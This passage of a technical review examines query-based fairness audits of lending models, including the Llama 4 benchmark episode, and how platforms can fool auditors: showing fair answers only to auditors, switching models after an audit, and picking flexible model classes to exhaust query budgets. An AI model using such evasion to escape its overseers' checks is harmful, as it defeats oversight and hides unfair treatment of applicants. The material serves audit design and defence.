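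The Llama 4 case does concern a model. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in LMArena's chatbot ranking, where it came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that Meta had labelled this version experimental, but that many users assumed it was the same as the public release. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a blogger on AI, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and added the public version to the site.

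Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him saying the results "were fudged a little bit". This is one senior employee's account, and it goes further than LMArena's statement, which described a difference over how to interpret its policy.

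Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena includes only publicly available models in its public ranking. Developers can still test unreleased models under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. If a developer releases a model during such a test, LMArena switches to its procedure for public models. These rules make it harder to mistake a special version for the public one. But when a developer runs the model on its own servers, LMArena still depends on the developer to serve voters the same version it serves customers.

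## Audits that use a declared model class

A query-only audit measures the model the platform is running at the time. The platform may later replace that model, and the old answers do little to limit how the new one treats people outside the sample. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) uses a declared model class to obtain an estimate that still holds after such a replacement.

### Estimates that survive a change of model

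First, the lender declares a model class H, such as linear classifiers. The auditor then sends queries one at a time and can choose each one based on the earlier answers. After the audit, the lender may switch from its model h to any other model in H that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that the lender has to keep those answers the same because the auditor could repeat an old query and notice a change.

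Yan and Zhang also assume that the auditor holds the applications and knows each applicant's group. The auditor can therefore calculate the gap for any given model without sending a query, and the only unknown is which model the lender uses.

Let S be the set of applications that the auditor has queried so far. The consistent models are the models in the declared class that give the same answers as the lender gave:

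H(h, S) = {h′ ∈ H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S}

The remaining spread is the largest difference in the gap μ between two consistent models:

remaining spread = max μ(h′) − min μ(h′), over all h′ in H(h, S)

Suppose the consistent models have gaps between 0.05 and 0.13, so the remaining spread is 0.08. If the auditor reports the midpoint, 0.09, the error is at most 0.04, even if the lender later switches to another consistent model. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof with error ε if it lies within ε of the gap of every consistent model. The auditor can stop as soon as the remaining spread is 2ε or less.

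The term "manipulation-proof" is too strong, because the guarantee covers only switches to consistent models. It does not cover the lender in the first example, which altered 25 of its answers to the auditor but not its customers' decisions. The model it uses for customers disagrees with those 25 answers, so that model is not consistent. To catch this lender, the auditor would have to repeat some queries in a way that the lender could not recognise.

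Another defence is to hide the queries. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the auditor draws the audit set at random from a larger pool of candidates, and the platform cannot see which ones. Suppose the auditor queries 50 applicants from each group out of a pool of 500 from each, and the lender wants to bring the measured gap down from 0.10 to 0.05. The lender needs to change about three answers if it can see the queries, but about 25 across the pool if it cannot, and somewhat more to guard against an unlucky draw. This defence requires no declared class, but it protects only the answers given during the audit, so the lender can still change its model afterwards.

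### Accurate on the day, wrong a week later

An example from Yan and Zhang shows that random sampling can fail badly if the platform later switches models. Suppose a lender has 800 applicants in group A, and every model in its declared class rejects all of group B. Within group A, the class can produce any pattern of decisions. The auditor queries 400 members of group A at random, receives 400 rejections and reports a gap of zero. This estimate is exactly right, because the lender's current model rejects everybody.

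The lender then switches to a model that still rejects those 400 applicants and accepts the other 400. The new model matches every answer the auditor received, but the gap is now 400/800, or 0.50. In the general version, the group has 2/ε² members and the auditor queries half of them. This lets the auditor estimate the gap to within about ε on the day of the audit, but the gap can later change by up to 1/2.

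A manipulation-proof estimate can also require far more queries than an ordinary one. Suppose group A had a million members and the auditor could tolerate an error of 0.25. By Hoeffding's inequality, 24 random queries would be enough to estimate the current gap with 90% confidence. A manipulation-proof estimate with the same error would require about 500,000 queries, because the lender can still change its decision on every applicant the auditor has not queried.

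### A cutoff on a known ranking

A declaration is most useful when the class is narrow. Suppose the lender ranks its 1,000 applicants by credit score, gives the auditor the ranking, and declares that it accepts everyone down to some cutoff and nobody below it. The declared class contains only 1,001 models, one for each possible number of acceptances from 0 to 1,000.

The auditor can find the right cutoff by binary search. It first asks about the applicant ranked 500th. The lender accepts, so it must also accept everyone ranked higher, and the cutoff lies between 500 and 1,000. The auditor next asks about number 750, whom the lender rejects, and then about numbers 625, 562, 531, 546, 554, 550, 552 and 551. Each answer roughly halves the number of possible cutoffs. After ten queries, the auditor knows that the lender accepts number 550 and rejects number 551, which determines all 1,000 decisions.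 The top 550 include 300 members of group A and 250 of group B, so the gap is 0.10 and the remaining spread is zero.

Eight of those ten queries only narrowed down where the cutoff falls in the ranking. The answers for numbers 550 and 551 are enough to bind the lender, because only one cutoff rule accepts the first and rejects the second. The lender can't change any decision and stay within its declared class without contradicting one of those two answers.

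Now suppose that the declaration is false and the lender could be using any model at all. If five of the ten queries concerned members of each group, the auditor has fixed five decisions out of 500 in group A and five out of 500 in group B. The lender could accept the other 495 in group A and reject the other 495 in group B, or do the reverse. The remaining spread is:

2 − (5/500 + 5/500) = 1.98

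The largest possible value is 2, since the gap ranges from −1 to 1. So the same ten answers determine the gap if the declaration is true, but give almost no information about it if the declaration is false.

The lender can exploit this without an erratic model. Suppose it accepts the top 550 applicants except for 50 members of group B who rank above number 500. It now accepts 300 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, so the true gap is 0.20. Binary search never queries the applicants above number 500, so the auditor reports a gap of 0.10 with no uncertainty.

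If the auditor also asked about 30 randomly chosen applicants from the top 499, it would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50 exceptions, and a single one would disprove the declaration. An auditor who relies on a declared class should therefore use some of its queries to try to refute it. But spot checks cannot rule out that the lender obeys the cutoff during the audit and introduces the exceptions afterwards.

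### Choosing the best next query

Binary search works because the cutoff rules form a simple sequence. For other finite classes, Yan and Zhang describe an algorithm that uses as few queries as possible in the worst case. It treats the audit as a game in which an opponent always gives the less helpful answer. Let V be the set of models that are still possible, and let V[x, y] be the models in V that give answer y to application x. The cost of V is the number of further queries the auditor needs against this opponent:

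Cost(V) = 0, if the remaining spread of V is at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]), otherwise

For each possible query, the auditor recursively calculates how many more queries could be needed after an acceptance and after a rejection, and takes the larger number. The auditor sends the query for which this number is smallest, discards the models that disagree with the answer, and repeats the process until the spread of the remaining gaps is small enough. The estimate is the midpoint between the largest and smallest remaining gaps.

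An auditor who accepts some error can stop before identifying the model. In the cutoff example, the first five answers leave 31 possible cutoffs, from 531 to 561. Any two of these cutoffs disagree on at most 30 applicants, so their gaps differ by at most 30/500, or 0.06. If the auditor accepts an error of 0.05, the allowed spread is 0.10, and five queries are enough.

Yan and Zhang proved that the algorithm never needs more than Cost(H) queries, and that no deterministic method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer in the worst case. They also compared the algorithm with simpler methods. In the table, N is the number of models in the class and d is the number of features that a linear classifier uses.

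| Method | Queries needed, ignoring constants | Still accurate after a switch within the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1/ε² | Not necessarily |
| Larger random sample | (1/ε²) log N | Yes |
| Learning a linear classifier | d log(1/ε) | Yes |
| Yan and Zhang's optimum | Cost(H) | Yes |

A larger random sample is enough because it can be accurate for all N models at once. Consistent models give identical answers on that sample, so their true gaps must be close together. The increase in sample size is small for a class of 1,001 cutoff rules, since the natural logarithm of 1,001 is about 7. If every pattern of decisions on 1,000 applicants is possible, N is 2 to the power of 1,000 and its logarithm is 693, so the bound on the sample size far exceeds the number of applicants.

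The figure for linear classifiers comes from research on active learning, in which a program learns a rule from queries it chooses. It applies to classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and only under suitable distributions of the data. With ten features and an error of 0.01, d log(1/ε) is about 46, while 1/ε² is 10,000. With 1,000 features and an error of 0.05, d log(1/ε) is the larger of the two, at about 3,000 compared with 400. These growth rates leave out constants, so they show which method is better only when the difference is large.

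Yan and Zhang give a more precise result for estimating today's gap alone, using linear classifiers and two groups whose features follow normal distributions. The auditor either searches along each feature for the point where the decision flips and calculates the gap from those points, or samples at random, whichever needs fewer queries. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about min(d, 1/ε²) queries, where d is the number of features and ε is the error, and no method can do better. At an error of 0.05, declaring that the model is linear therefore stops saving queries once the model uses more than a few hundred features. The declaration may still be useful for the later guarantee, which ordinary sampling does not provide.

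### Why auditors cannot use the optimum

To calculate Cost(H), the auditor has to look ahead through the possible sequences of queries and answers. Yan and Zhang proved that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently, no program can always approximate Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3 ln N in time polynomial in the number of models, the number of applicants and 1/ε. The proof connects the audit to the problem of finding the shallowest decision tree that tells a set of objects apart, for which other researchers had already proved a similar result.

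They therefore designed a second algorithm, which makes random choices and avoids calculating the cost:

1. A learning program proposes a model that fits all the answers so far.
2. The auditor looks for a small set of applications that would settle the audit if the lender's answers matched the proposed model. To do so, the auditor repeatedly finds the two models with the largest and smallest gaps that agree with the proposal on the set, and adds applications until those gaps differ by at most 2ε.
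3. The auditor sends the set to the lender. If every answer matches the proposal, the audit is over. If not, the learning program has made a mistake, and it proposes another model.

A good learning program can make only a limited number of mistakes, M, so the process ends. The number of queries is at most about Cost(H) × M × log(NM/δ) × log(number of applicants), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. This bound can be very loose. For the cutoff rules with an error of 0.05, Cost(H) is at most 5 and M is about 10. If δ is 0.05, the product is roughly 4,200 queries for 1,000 applicants, before any constant factor. The algorithm may do much better in practice. In Yan and Zhang's experiments, it left a smaller spread than active learning or random sampling with the same number of queries.

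Those experiments used linear models and two small datasets, one on school students and the other on COMPAS. Godinot and colleagues doubt that the algorithm would be practical for large models, because step 2 requires the auditor to train many models from the declared class. An auditor can train many linear classifiers in seconds, but training many networks that each take weeks would not be feasible.

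### Classes that can fit any answers

Godinot and colleagues asked what happens when the declared class is so flexible that it contains every possible pattern of decisions. They proved that the remaining spread then depends only on the share of each group that the auditor has queried:

remaining spread = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

The auditor can't infer anything about other applicants from an answer about one, because the class contains models that give the same answer for that applicant and different answers for the others. Choosing particular applicants within a group therefore doesn't help. Godinot and colleagues show in their "No need to aim" theorem that no strategy, even an adaptive one, leaves a smaller spread than a random sample with the same number from each group.

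For the lender, a manipulation-proof estimate with an error of 0.05 requires a spread of at most 0.10. With equal numbers from both groups, the auditor would have to query 950 of the 1,000 applicants.

The auditor's one remaining choice is how to divide the queries between the groups. If group B had 300 members and group A 700, each query in group B would reduce the spread by 1/300 and each query in group A by 1/700. A hundred queries split in proportion to group size would leave a spread of 1.80, while a hundred in group B alone would leave 1.67.

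The theorem also applies to an auditor who does not know the model class, because that auditor has to allow for every model. Godinot and colleagues conclude that knowing the class is necessary but not sufficient for a more efficient manipulation-proof audit by queries.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, later calculated how far a platform could widen the gap after an audit if any model is possible. To widen the gap, the lender would accept the 200 members of group A it now rejects and reject the 250 members of group B it now accepts, reversing 450 decisions. Ten queries can prevent at most ten of these reversals, so the gap can grow by at least (450 − 10)/500, or 0.88, from 0.10 to 0.98. This minimum assumes that all ten queries fall among those 450 applicants, which the auditor could not ensure without knowing the lender's decisions in advance.

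They also found that measuring the gap conflicts with preventing the platform from changing it later. To block later changes, an auditor should query the applicants whose decisions the platform would most like to reverse, but those applicants are not a representative sample. Suppose the lender's auditor has 100 queries. If the auditor chooses them perfectly to block changes, the gap can still grow by 0.70. If the auditor has to query 50 people from each group, and the sample has to show the true gap to within 0.05, the gap can grow by about 0.79.

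### From total flexibility to realistic models

Few real model classes can produce every pattern of decisions on every possible applicant. To study a less flexible class, Godinot and colleagues used an artificial "dictionary" model, which stores the answers for m applicants and rejects everyone else. The model is impractical for lending, but its flexibility depends only on m.

Suppose the lender declares a dictionary with room for 100 answers, and the auditor's ten queries, five per group, all return rejections. The lender could use its whole memory to accept 100 members of group A, for a gap of 0.20, or 100 members of group B, for a gap of −0.20, so the remaining spread is 0.40. With room for 495 answers, it could accept everyone in one group whom the auditor had not queried, and the spread would be 1.98. So a dictionary that can store fewer than half the decisions may be as hard to audit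 as a class with no limits.

Godinot and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 inputs, 30% of them in one group. When the dictionary could store 500 answers, even the best set of 300 queries left a spread of about 1. When it could store more than 700 answers, the best set of 100 queries was no better than a random set.

They then considered models that fit their training data perfectly, however arbitrary the labels, and still perform well on new cases. Researchers call this "benign overfitting" and have observed it in large neural networks and some simpler models. A platform that uses such models can train one to give the answers the auditor expects on the audit set and to optimize for another goal everywhere else. The platform can do this without lying to the auditor about any individual decision.

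Suppose the lender's class contains a model that matches the ten audit answers and, among the other 990 applicants, accepts group A and rejects group B with at most 49 mistakes. Each mistake reduces the gap by 1/500, so together they reduce it by at most 0.098. If the class also contains a model that does the reverse equally well, the remaining spread is at least 1.78. The models' mistakes therefore help the auditor little. The argument requires models that can tell the groups apart, either because the application states the group or because other details reveal it.

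Godinot and colleagues conclude that, for classes like these, no audit strategy gives a better guarantee than random sampling. Their proof is less complete than the "No need to aim" theorem. The proof sets a minimum for the remaining spread that depends only on how many people the auditor queries in each group. Carefully chosen queries might still get closer to that minimum than random ones.

### Experiments on four families of models

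To test the connection between flexibility and auditability, Godinot and colleagues trained linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They tried about 500 settings, such as limits on tree depth, and treated each combination of model type and setting as a separate class. The data came from three tables: 395 school students, 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS dataset and 22,268 adults whose income the models had to predict. Each audit set contained a random 10% of its table.

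They measured capacity, a model class's ability to fit arbitrary answers, with a version of Rademacher complexity. The experimenter labels a set of inputs at random and finds the model in the class that best reproduces the labels. The score is the share of labels that model gets right minus the share it gets wrong, averaged over many random labellings. It is 1 for a class that can fit any labelling and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

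Godinot measures the remaining spread by training two models that match all the audit answers, one to have as large a gap as possible and the other as small a gap as possible. If training doesn't reach the most extreme models, the measured spread is smaller than the true one.

The remaining spread rose with capacity on all three datasets. On the student and income data, it came close to the maximum of 2 for the most flexible classes. The effect was weaker on COMPAS, where no class had a capacity above 0.2. Linear models and perceptrons left very little spread on the two larger datasets, but they were harder to audit on the student data, which was small enough for them to fit much of it. A declared linear classifier can therefore still be hard to audit if it has many features and the auditor has few cases.

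The settings that performed best on new data were usually easy to audit. On the COMPAS and income data, they had low capacity and a remaining spread close to zero. A lender that wanted only accurate predictions would probably have chosen one of them.

A lender that wanted to escape scrutiny could choose a different model class with little loss of accuracy. For each family, Godinot and colleagues compared the most accurate class with the class that left the largest spread. They call the difference in test accuracy the "cost of exhaustion", since the platform exhausts the auditor's budget. It was below 1% in every case except decision trees and linear models on the student data. The platform chooses its class before declaring it, so even a truthful declaration can be useless to the auditor.

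The cost of exhaustion compares the best model in each class, so it measures how much accuracy a platform gives up by declaring a flexible class. It does not measure the accuracy of the unfair model that the platform might switch to later, which could be much lower. The low cost of exhaustion for linear models is also less alarming than it looks, because on the larger tables even the most difficult linear class was fairly easy to audit.

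A possible remedy is for the regulator to refuse needlessly flexible model classes. If the most accurate classes on the COMPAS and income data were already easy to audit, this would not have made the predictions there worse. The regulator would still need to check that the platform used the class it declared.

Verma and colleagues found that, for realistic model classes, well-chosen queries can leave less room for later manipulation than random ones. They tested logistic regression (a kind of linear classifier) and neural networks on the student data, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. Their auditor concentrated on cases near the boundary between acceptance and rejection, where a small change to the model is most likely to reverse the decision. The advantage over random queries was larger for neural networks. More queries reduced the room for manipulation further but did not eliminate it.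 Part of the improvement came from deeper access, because the auditor ranked cases by their distance from the boundary or by the model's confidence, and yes-or-no answers alone do not supply that information.

### What the name of a large neural network is worth

The experiments covered yes-or-no decisions, two groups and tabular data. They included no language models, and no neural networks as large as those AI companies now use. Godinot and colleagues say their results extend to related measures that compare how often two groups receive a given outcome, but that manipulation-proof audits of other properties, such as privacy, remain an open problem.

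The reasoning nevertheless suggests that disclosing the name of a large neural architecture barely helps the auditor. If a network can fit any answers on the audit set and do almost anything elsewhere, the auditor faces roughly the same range of possibilities as without the disclosure.

Precise declarations can be more useful. "A decision tree" could mean a tree with thousands of branches, while "a decision tree with at most two questions on any path" allows at most four distinct outcomes. A model that includes a neural network can also belong to a narrow class. Suppose the lender uses a public, downloadable network to turn each application into 50 numbers, and trains only a linear classifier on top. If the auditor can run the same network and the lender left its weights unchanged, the only unknown part is a linear classifier with 50 features, which is a much smaller problem than the size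 of the network suggests.

Godinot and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion for regulation that auditors need more than query access even when they know the model class. They recommend either deeper access or certificates, in which the platform does most of the computation by proving a property, and the auditor only has to check the proof. Their evidence supports this for flexible models and for audits that must remain valid after the platform changes its model. The conclusion is less relevant to an auditor who only wants to measure the current gap, which random sampling can estimate.

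### Fourier analysis in place of a declaration

An auditor can also assume something about the structure of the decisions without asking the platform to name a model class. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) uses the fact that any yes-or-no rule on yes-or-no features is a weighted sum of products of those features, with each feature coded as +1 or −1. The weights are called Fourier coefficients.

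For the lender, code acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, and membership of group A as +1 and of group B as −1. In this simple case, the coefficient for group membership is the average, over all applicants, of the decision times the group:

(300 − 200 − 250 + 250)/1,000 = 0.10

This equals the demographic parity gap because the two groups are the same size. If they differed in size, the auditor would need a further calculation.

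A rule with 20 features has more than a million coefficients, but their squares add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can have a square of 0.01 or more. The auditor finds the large ones with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. It splits the patterns into those that include a given feature and those that do not, and uses queries to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each half. It then discards any half whose sum is too small and splits the others again. The auditor assumes that the small coefficients can be ignored.

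The aim is to avoid reconstructing the whole model, because a reconstruction can produce large errors when one group is small. Suppose an auditor's reconstruction of the lender's model is wrong about ten applicants out of 1,000. If each group has 500 people, the measured gap between the groups can be off by at most 10/500, or 0.02, but if group B has only 50 people, it can be off by 10/50, or 0.20.

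To estimate the demographic parity gap to within an error of ε, the Fourier method needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, the same as random sampling. In theory, it needs fewer queries for other properties, such as how often a small change to an application reverses the decision. For these it needs on the order of 1/ε queries. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 100 queries instead of 10,000 for an error of 0.01.

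Ajarra and colleagues tested their method on three datasets and report smaller errors in estimating the gap than with uniform sampling for all nine combinations of data and model. For logistic regression, the error fell from 0.077 to 0.006 on COMPAS, but only from 0.254 to 0.220 on data about drug use, which is still too large to be useful to a regulator with a limit of 0.05. The published errors on COMPAS and the student data are also identical for two of the three types of model. This is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying mistake, so these comparisons deserve some caution.

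Ajarra and colleagues also use "manipulation-proof" in a looser sense than Yan and Zhang do. Their auditor identifies a very large set of models that all have nearly the same gap, even though some disagree with the platform's model about many individuals. If the platform switches to another model in this set, the audit result still holds. But a model outside the set can also match the platform's old answers, so the method shows which changes would be safe without preventing the others.

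### Allowing honest updates

Yan and Zhang's guarantee also constrains honest platforms. If the audit answers nearly determine a lender's model, the lender can hardly improve it without contradicting those answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider this too restrictive because companies have good reasons to change models and even model classes. For example, a lender might replace a linear classifier with a neural network when its market becomes more volatile.

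In this version, the auditor does not need to know the class of the original model. The platform supplies decisions from that model and declares the class of model it intends to move to. The auditor then looks for models in the new class that have the same gap as the original model, even if their decisions on individual applicants differ. The lender could reverse ten approvals and ten denials within group A without changing the gap.

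The auditor needs on the order of SP/ε² labelled cases, where SP is the SP dimension, a new measure of a model class's capacity. Ajarra and Basu name it after statistical parity, another term for demographic parity. The usual measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases on which a class can produce every pattern of decisions. The SP dimension counts patterns as equivalent when they discriminate between the groups in the same way. For linear classifiers with two features, this reduces the eight patterns on three cases to five. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension.

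In an experiment with 1,000 labelled cases, the researchers started with logistic regression and then declared a new class, either small neural networks or random forests (collections of decision trees). The error in the estimated gap was about 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student data. The researchers used a limited sample of models to represent each new class because they could not search all of it.

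Ajarra and Basu prove that this approach cannot audit model classes of unlimited capacity. The proof does not apply to real neural networks, which have a finite number of weights, but auditing them can still require far more than an auditor's budget allows. Ajarra and Basu suggest applying the method to language models, which developers update often, but leave this to future work. Such an audit would still rely on the platform's declaration, because the auditor's list of acceptable replacements is useful only if the platform picks its next model from that list.

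## Audits that use training data or labelled examples

A platform can disclose data, such as past applications and its decisions on them, instead of declaring its model class. An auditor can also gather data without the platform's help, for example by buying repayment records from a credit bureau. The auditor can learn from the platform's data who the real applicants are, which is hard to find out any other way. The auditor's own data are less complete, but they can help show whether the platform's answers are believable, provided the platform doesn't know what those data contain.

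### How unrepresentative test cases distort the gap

Test cases that do not resemble the real applicants can give the wrong gap even if the platform answers every query honestly, as in the example of the lender's existing customers. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) call this error population bias in *P2NIA*. They measure the difference between the test cases and the real applicants by the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two populations. They prove that if this distance is α, the error in the gap can be as large as α.

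Their proof can be adapted to the lender. Suppose the lender accepts half of each group among applicants who live in the country, but everyone in group A and nobody in group B among applicants who live abroad. None of its real applicants live abroad, so the real gap is zero. If 20% of the auditor's test cases live abroad, the total variation distance is 0.20, and the auditor measures a gap of 0.20.

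The theorem gives an example of a large error but does not set an upper limit on the error. If group B makes up 10% of applicants and the auditor's test cases are unrepresentative for a fifth of that group, the distance is 0.02, but the error in group B's acceptance rate, and so in the gap, can be 0.20.

To see how much this matters with real data, the researchers trained a model on census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in California was 0.01. When they measured the gap with people from another state, the result was wrong by about 0.13 on average. An auditor using data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have failed the model under a limit of 0.2.

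That limit is the paper's version of the American 80% rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. The rule is about the ratio of the rates, so a difference smaller than 0.2 can also break it.

### What the platform releases under P2NIA

P2NIA stands for "Privacy-Preserving Non-Iterative Auditing". The auditor makes one request, receives one file and never queries the model:

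1. The auditor tells the platform which groups to compare and how many records to send.
2. The platform runs its model on its internal data, and adds each decision to the person's record.
3. To protect privacy, the platform either prepares to add noise to the records or trains a program that can generate artificial ones with similar statistics.
4. The platform produces the number of records the auditor asked for.
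5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the gap from the file.

The privacy protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what the platform releases. Including or excluding that record can change the probability of any particular release by a factor of at most e^ε. The platform chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

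The simplest of the three methods that the researchers tried is randomised response. For each entry in a record, the platform keeps the true value with probability p and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values. If the entry has k possible values:

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

For a decision to accept or reject, k is 2. If ε is 1, the platform keeps the true decision with a probability of about 0.73. Suppose the lender randomises only its decisions. Group A's acceptance rate in the file is then 0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27, or about 0.546, and group B's stays at 0.50, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.046. Since the auditor knows p, they can divide the observed gap by 0.73 − 0.27 to recover the true gap of 0.10, apart from sampling error.

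The other two methods, MST and AIM, count how often certain combinations of attributes occur, add noise to the counts, and generate artificial records that fit the noisy counts. The researchers made both methods preserve the counts that link a person's group, true outcome and decision, because the fairness measures depend on them.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested P2NIA with random forests on two American census datasets, Adult (32,561 people) and Folktables (378,816 people). In these experiments, the platform released data based on the 20% of records it had not used for training.

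With ε at 10, all three methods gave estimates close to the true gap, even from fairly small files. The black-box estimate improved more slowly as the sample grew, and it converged to a wrong value. The synthetic data also reduced the error for two fairness measures that use the true outcome, while randomised response did about as well as the black-box audit or better.

Stronger privacy made the estimates less accurate, so the most accurate results came from the setting that protects people least. On the Folktables data, MST and AIM were also erratic at intermediate values of ε. The paper notes that companies use values as high as 10, and that Apple has reported 4 and 8, but the formal guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak (a factor of 22,000).

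The comparison also favours P2NIA because its black-box auditor knows unusually little. This auditor knows only which values each attribute can take and treats them all as equally likely, so the test cases would include far too many unlikely combinations, such as teenagers with doctorates. A real auditor could start from public statistics, although the California example suggests that these may not be good enough either.

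### The honesty that P2NIA requires

P2NIA assumes that the platform is honest. The platform carries out steps 2 to 5 by itself, and the auditor sees only the finished file. The auditor has to trust that the platform ran the model it uses for customers and started from a fair selection of its records. Fukuchi and colleagues proved that a doctored sample can look genuine, so the auditor cannot confirm the selection from the file alone.

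The privacy protection makes checking even harder. With real records, the auditor could contact a few applicants and ask whether the lender had really accepted them, but artificial records don't correspond to real people.

The demographic parity gap depends on only four numbers, the acceptances and rejections in each group, so the auditor also learns little more from the file than from a letter in which the lender states them. A file that preserves those numbers with some noise is about as trustworthy as the letter. The records are more useful if the auditor later wants to examine something else, such as the gap among applicants under 30, but MST and AIM preserve such details only if the platform included them in the counts.

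P2NIA therefore solves the problem of the auditor not knowing about the applicants. It could work well for a company that wants an accurate audit, but it doesn't protect against one that wants to mislead the auditor. Cryptographic proofs could show that the file came from the platform's real data and model, though Godinot describes such protocols as intrusive for the platform and not yet adopted.

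### Testing whether the answers are plausible

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the platform recognises every audit query, sees all of them before answering any, and can alter whatever it likes. This is deliberately a worst case, but parts of it are realistic. Regulators usually have to notify a platform before they audit it, and using a research interface reveals who the auditor is.

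The demographic parity gap is the easiest fairness measure to falsify under these conditions, because it depends only on the decisions and not on whether they were right. The researchers therefore add a second test, which compares the answers with what the auditor already knows. This knowledge, which they call the auditor prior, is the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect for the task. It can be a declared model class, or the set of models that agree with answers the auditor has already collected from the public website.

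Let F be the set of fair models, meaning those with a gap of zero, and let H_a be the auditor prior. The auditor asks two questions about h_auditor, the model as the platform shows it to them:

- Is the model fair? (Is h_auditor in F?)
- Are the answers plausible? (Is h_auditor in H_a?)

The paper treats the second question as a test of honesty, which slightly overstates what it can show. If the prior is right, a platform that fails has probably altered its answers. Passing shows only that the answers could have come from a reasonable model, and the platform may still serve its customers a different one.

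The researchers make two assumptions about the prior. First, the model customers face, h_user, is in H_a, so an honest platform never fails the plausibility test. Second, H_a and F have at least one model in common. Otherwise, every plausible model would be unfair, and the auditor could fail the platform without querying it.

### Why a known prior gives no protection

The second assumption leads directly to a discouraging theorem. If the platform knows the auditor prior, it can always appear both fair and honest.

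The platform knows F because the definition of fairness is public, and it is assumed to know H_a, so it can work out which models are in both sets. By the second assumption, at least one such model exists. If the platform answers the auditor with that model, it passes both tests, whatever model it uses for customers.

The theorem applies however detailed or accurate the prior is, so a regulator cannot rely on a public dataset. It cannot rely on a declared model class either, because the platform made the declaration and therefore knows the class. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues see this as a new explanation for why such declarations gave so little protection in the earlier work on flexible models.

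The theorem also limits what auditors can do with data the platform supplies. The lender knows every record in a file it prepared, so the auditor cannot use that file to catch the lender lying about those cases. To test plausibility, an auditor needs information the platform does not have.

### A secret set of labelled cases

Ideally, the auditor would compare the platform's answers in the audit with genuine answers it gave to customers, but auditors can seldom get enough of those. The researchers suggest instead using a set of cases whose correct answers, or labels, the auditor knows and keeps secret. The platform sees the cases when the auditor sends them as queries, but not the labels.

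Godinot sets out the method as a pass-or-fail procedure. The auditor sends the cases to the platform, counts how often its answers disagree with the labels, and calculates the gap. The platform passes if the share of disagreements is below a threshold, τ, and the gap is below the permitted limit. As printed, the procedure uses the signed gap, so an auditor would need to take the absolute value to catch a platform that favours the other group.

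Suppose the auditor of the lender has bureau records showing which of the 1,000 applicants are creditworthy. In these records, 295 people in group A and 255 in group B are labelled creditworthy, a gap of 0.08. The lender's genuine decisions differ from the labels for 150 applicants (15%), and the auditor sets τ at 16%.

As in the earlier example, the lender reports 25 of its rejections in group B as acceptances, which lowers the measured gap from 0.10 to the permitted 0.05. Of its 250 rejections in group B, 40 were of people labelled creditworthy. If the 25 altered answers are typical of these rejections, about four now agree with the labels and 21 disagree. Total disagreements rise from 150 (15%) to 167 (16.7%), and the lender fails.

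But if about half of the 25 people were creditworthy, the new agreements and disagreements would roughly cancel out and the total would stay near 150. The lender would then pass both tests while its customers still faced a gap of 0.10. The method works only to the extent that false answers are also less accurate.

### The chance of detection

The other important quantity is δ, the distance from the auditor's labels to the nearest set of fair answers. In the example, each changed label moves the gap by 1/500, so closing the labels' own gap of 0.08 takes at least 40 changes. When δ is large, any fair set of answers has to disagree with many labels, so a false set is easier to notice.

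Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use geometry to calculate the chance of detection. They treat the answers to n cases as a point in n-dimensional space and allow fractional answers as well as 0 and 1. The fair answers form a flat surface, and the plausible answers form a ball of radius τ around the labels. A manipulating platform moves from its genuine answers to the nearest point on the fair surface, and the auditor detects the manipulation if that point is outside the ball. Here δ and τ are straight-line distances, so their values differ from the counts in the lender example.

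The auditor does not know where in the ball the genuine answers are, so the researchers assume that every position is equally likely. The probability of detection is then:

P = 1 − (1/W_n) × [∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2)]

The integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and W_n is the same integral from 0 to π/2.

This is a corrected version of the formula. The paper, apparently including the proceedings version, and Godinot's thesis both have a minus sign inside the brackets where there should be a plus. With two cases and δ/τ at 0.5, the printed formula gives an impossible probability of 1.16, while the correct value is 0.06. The proof adds up the volumes correctly, and the sign error comes from its last simplification.

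The corrected formula gives these probabilities:

| Number of cases, n | δ/τ = 0.1 | δ/τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.20 | more than 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | more than 0.999 |

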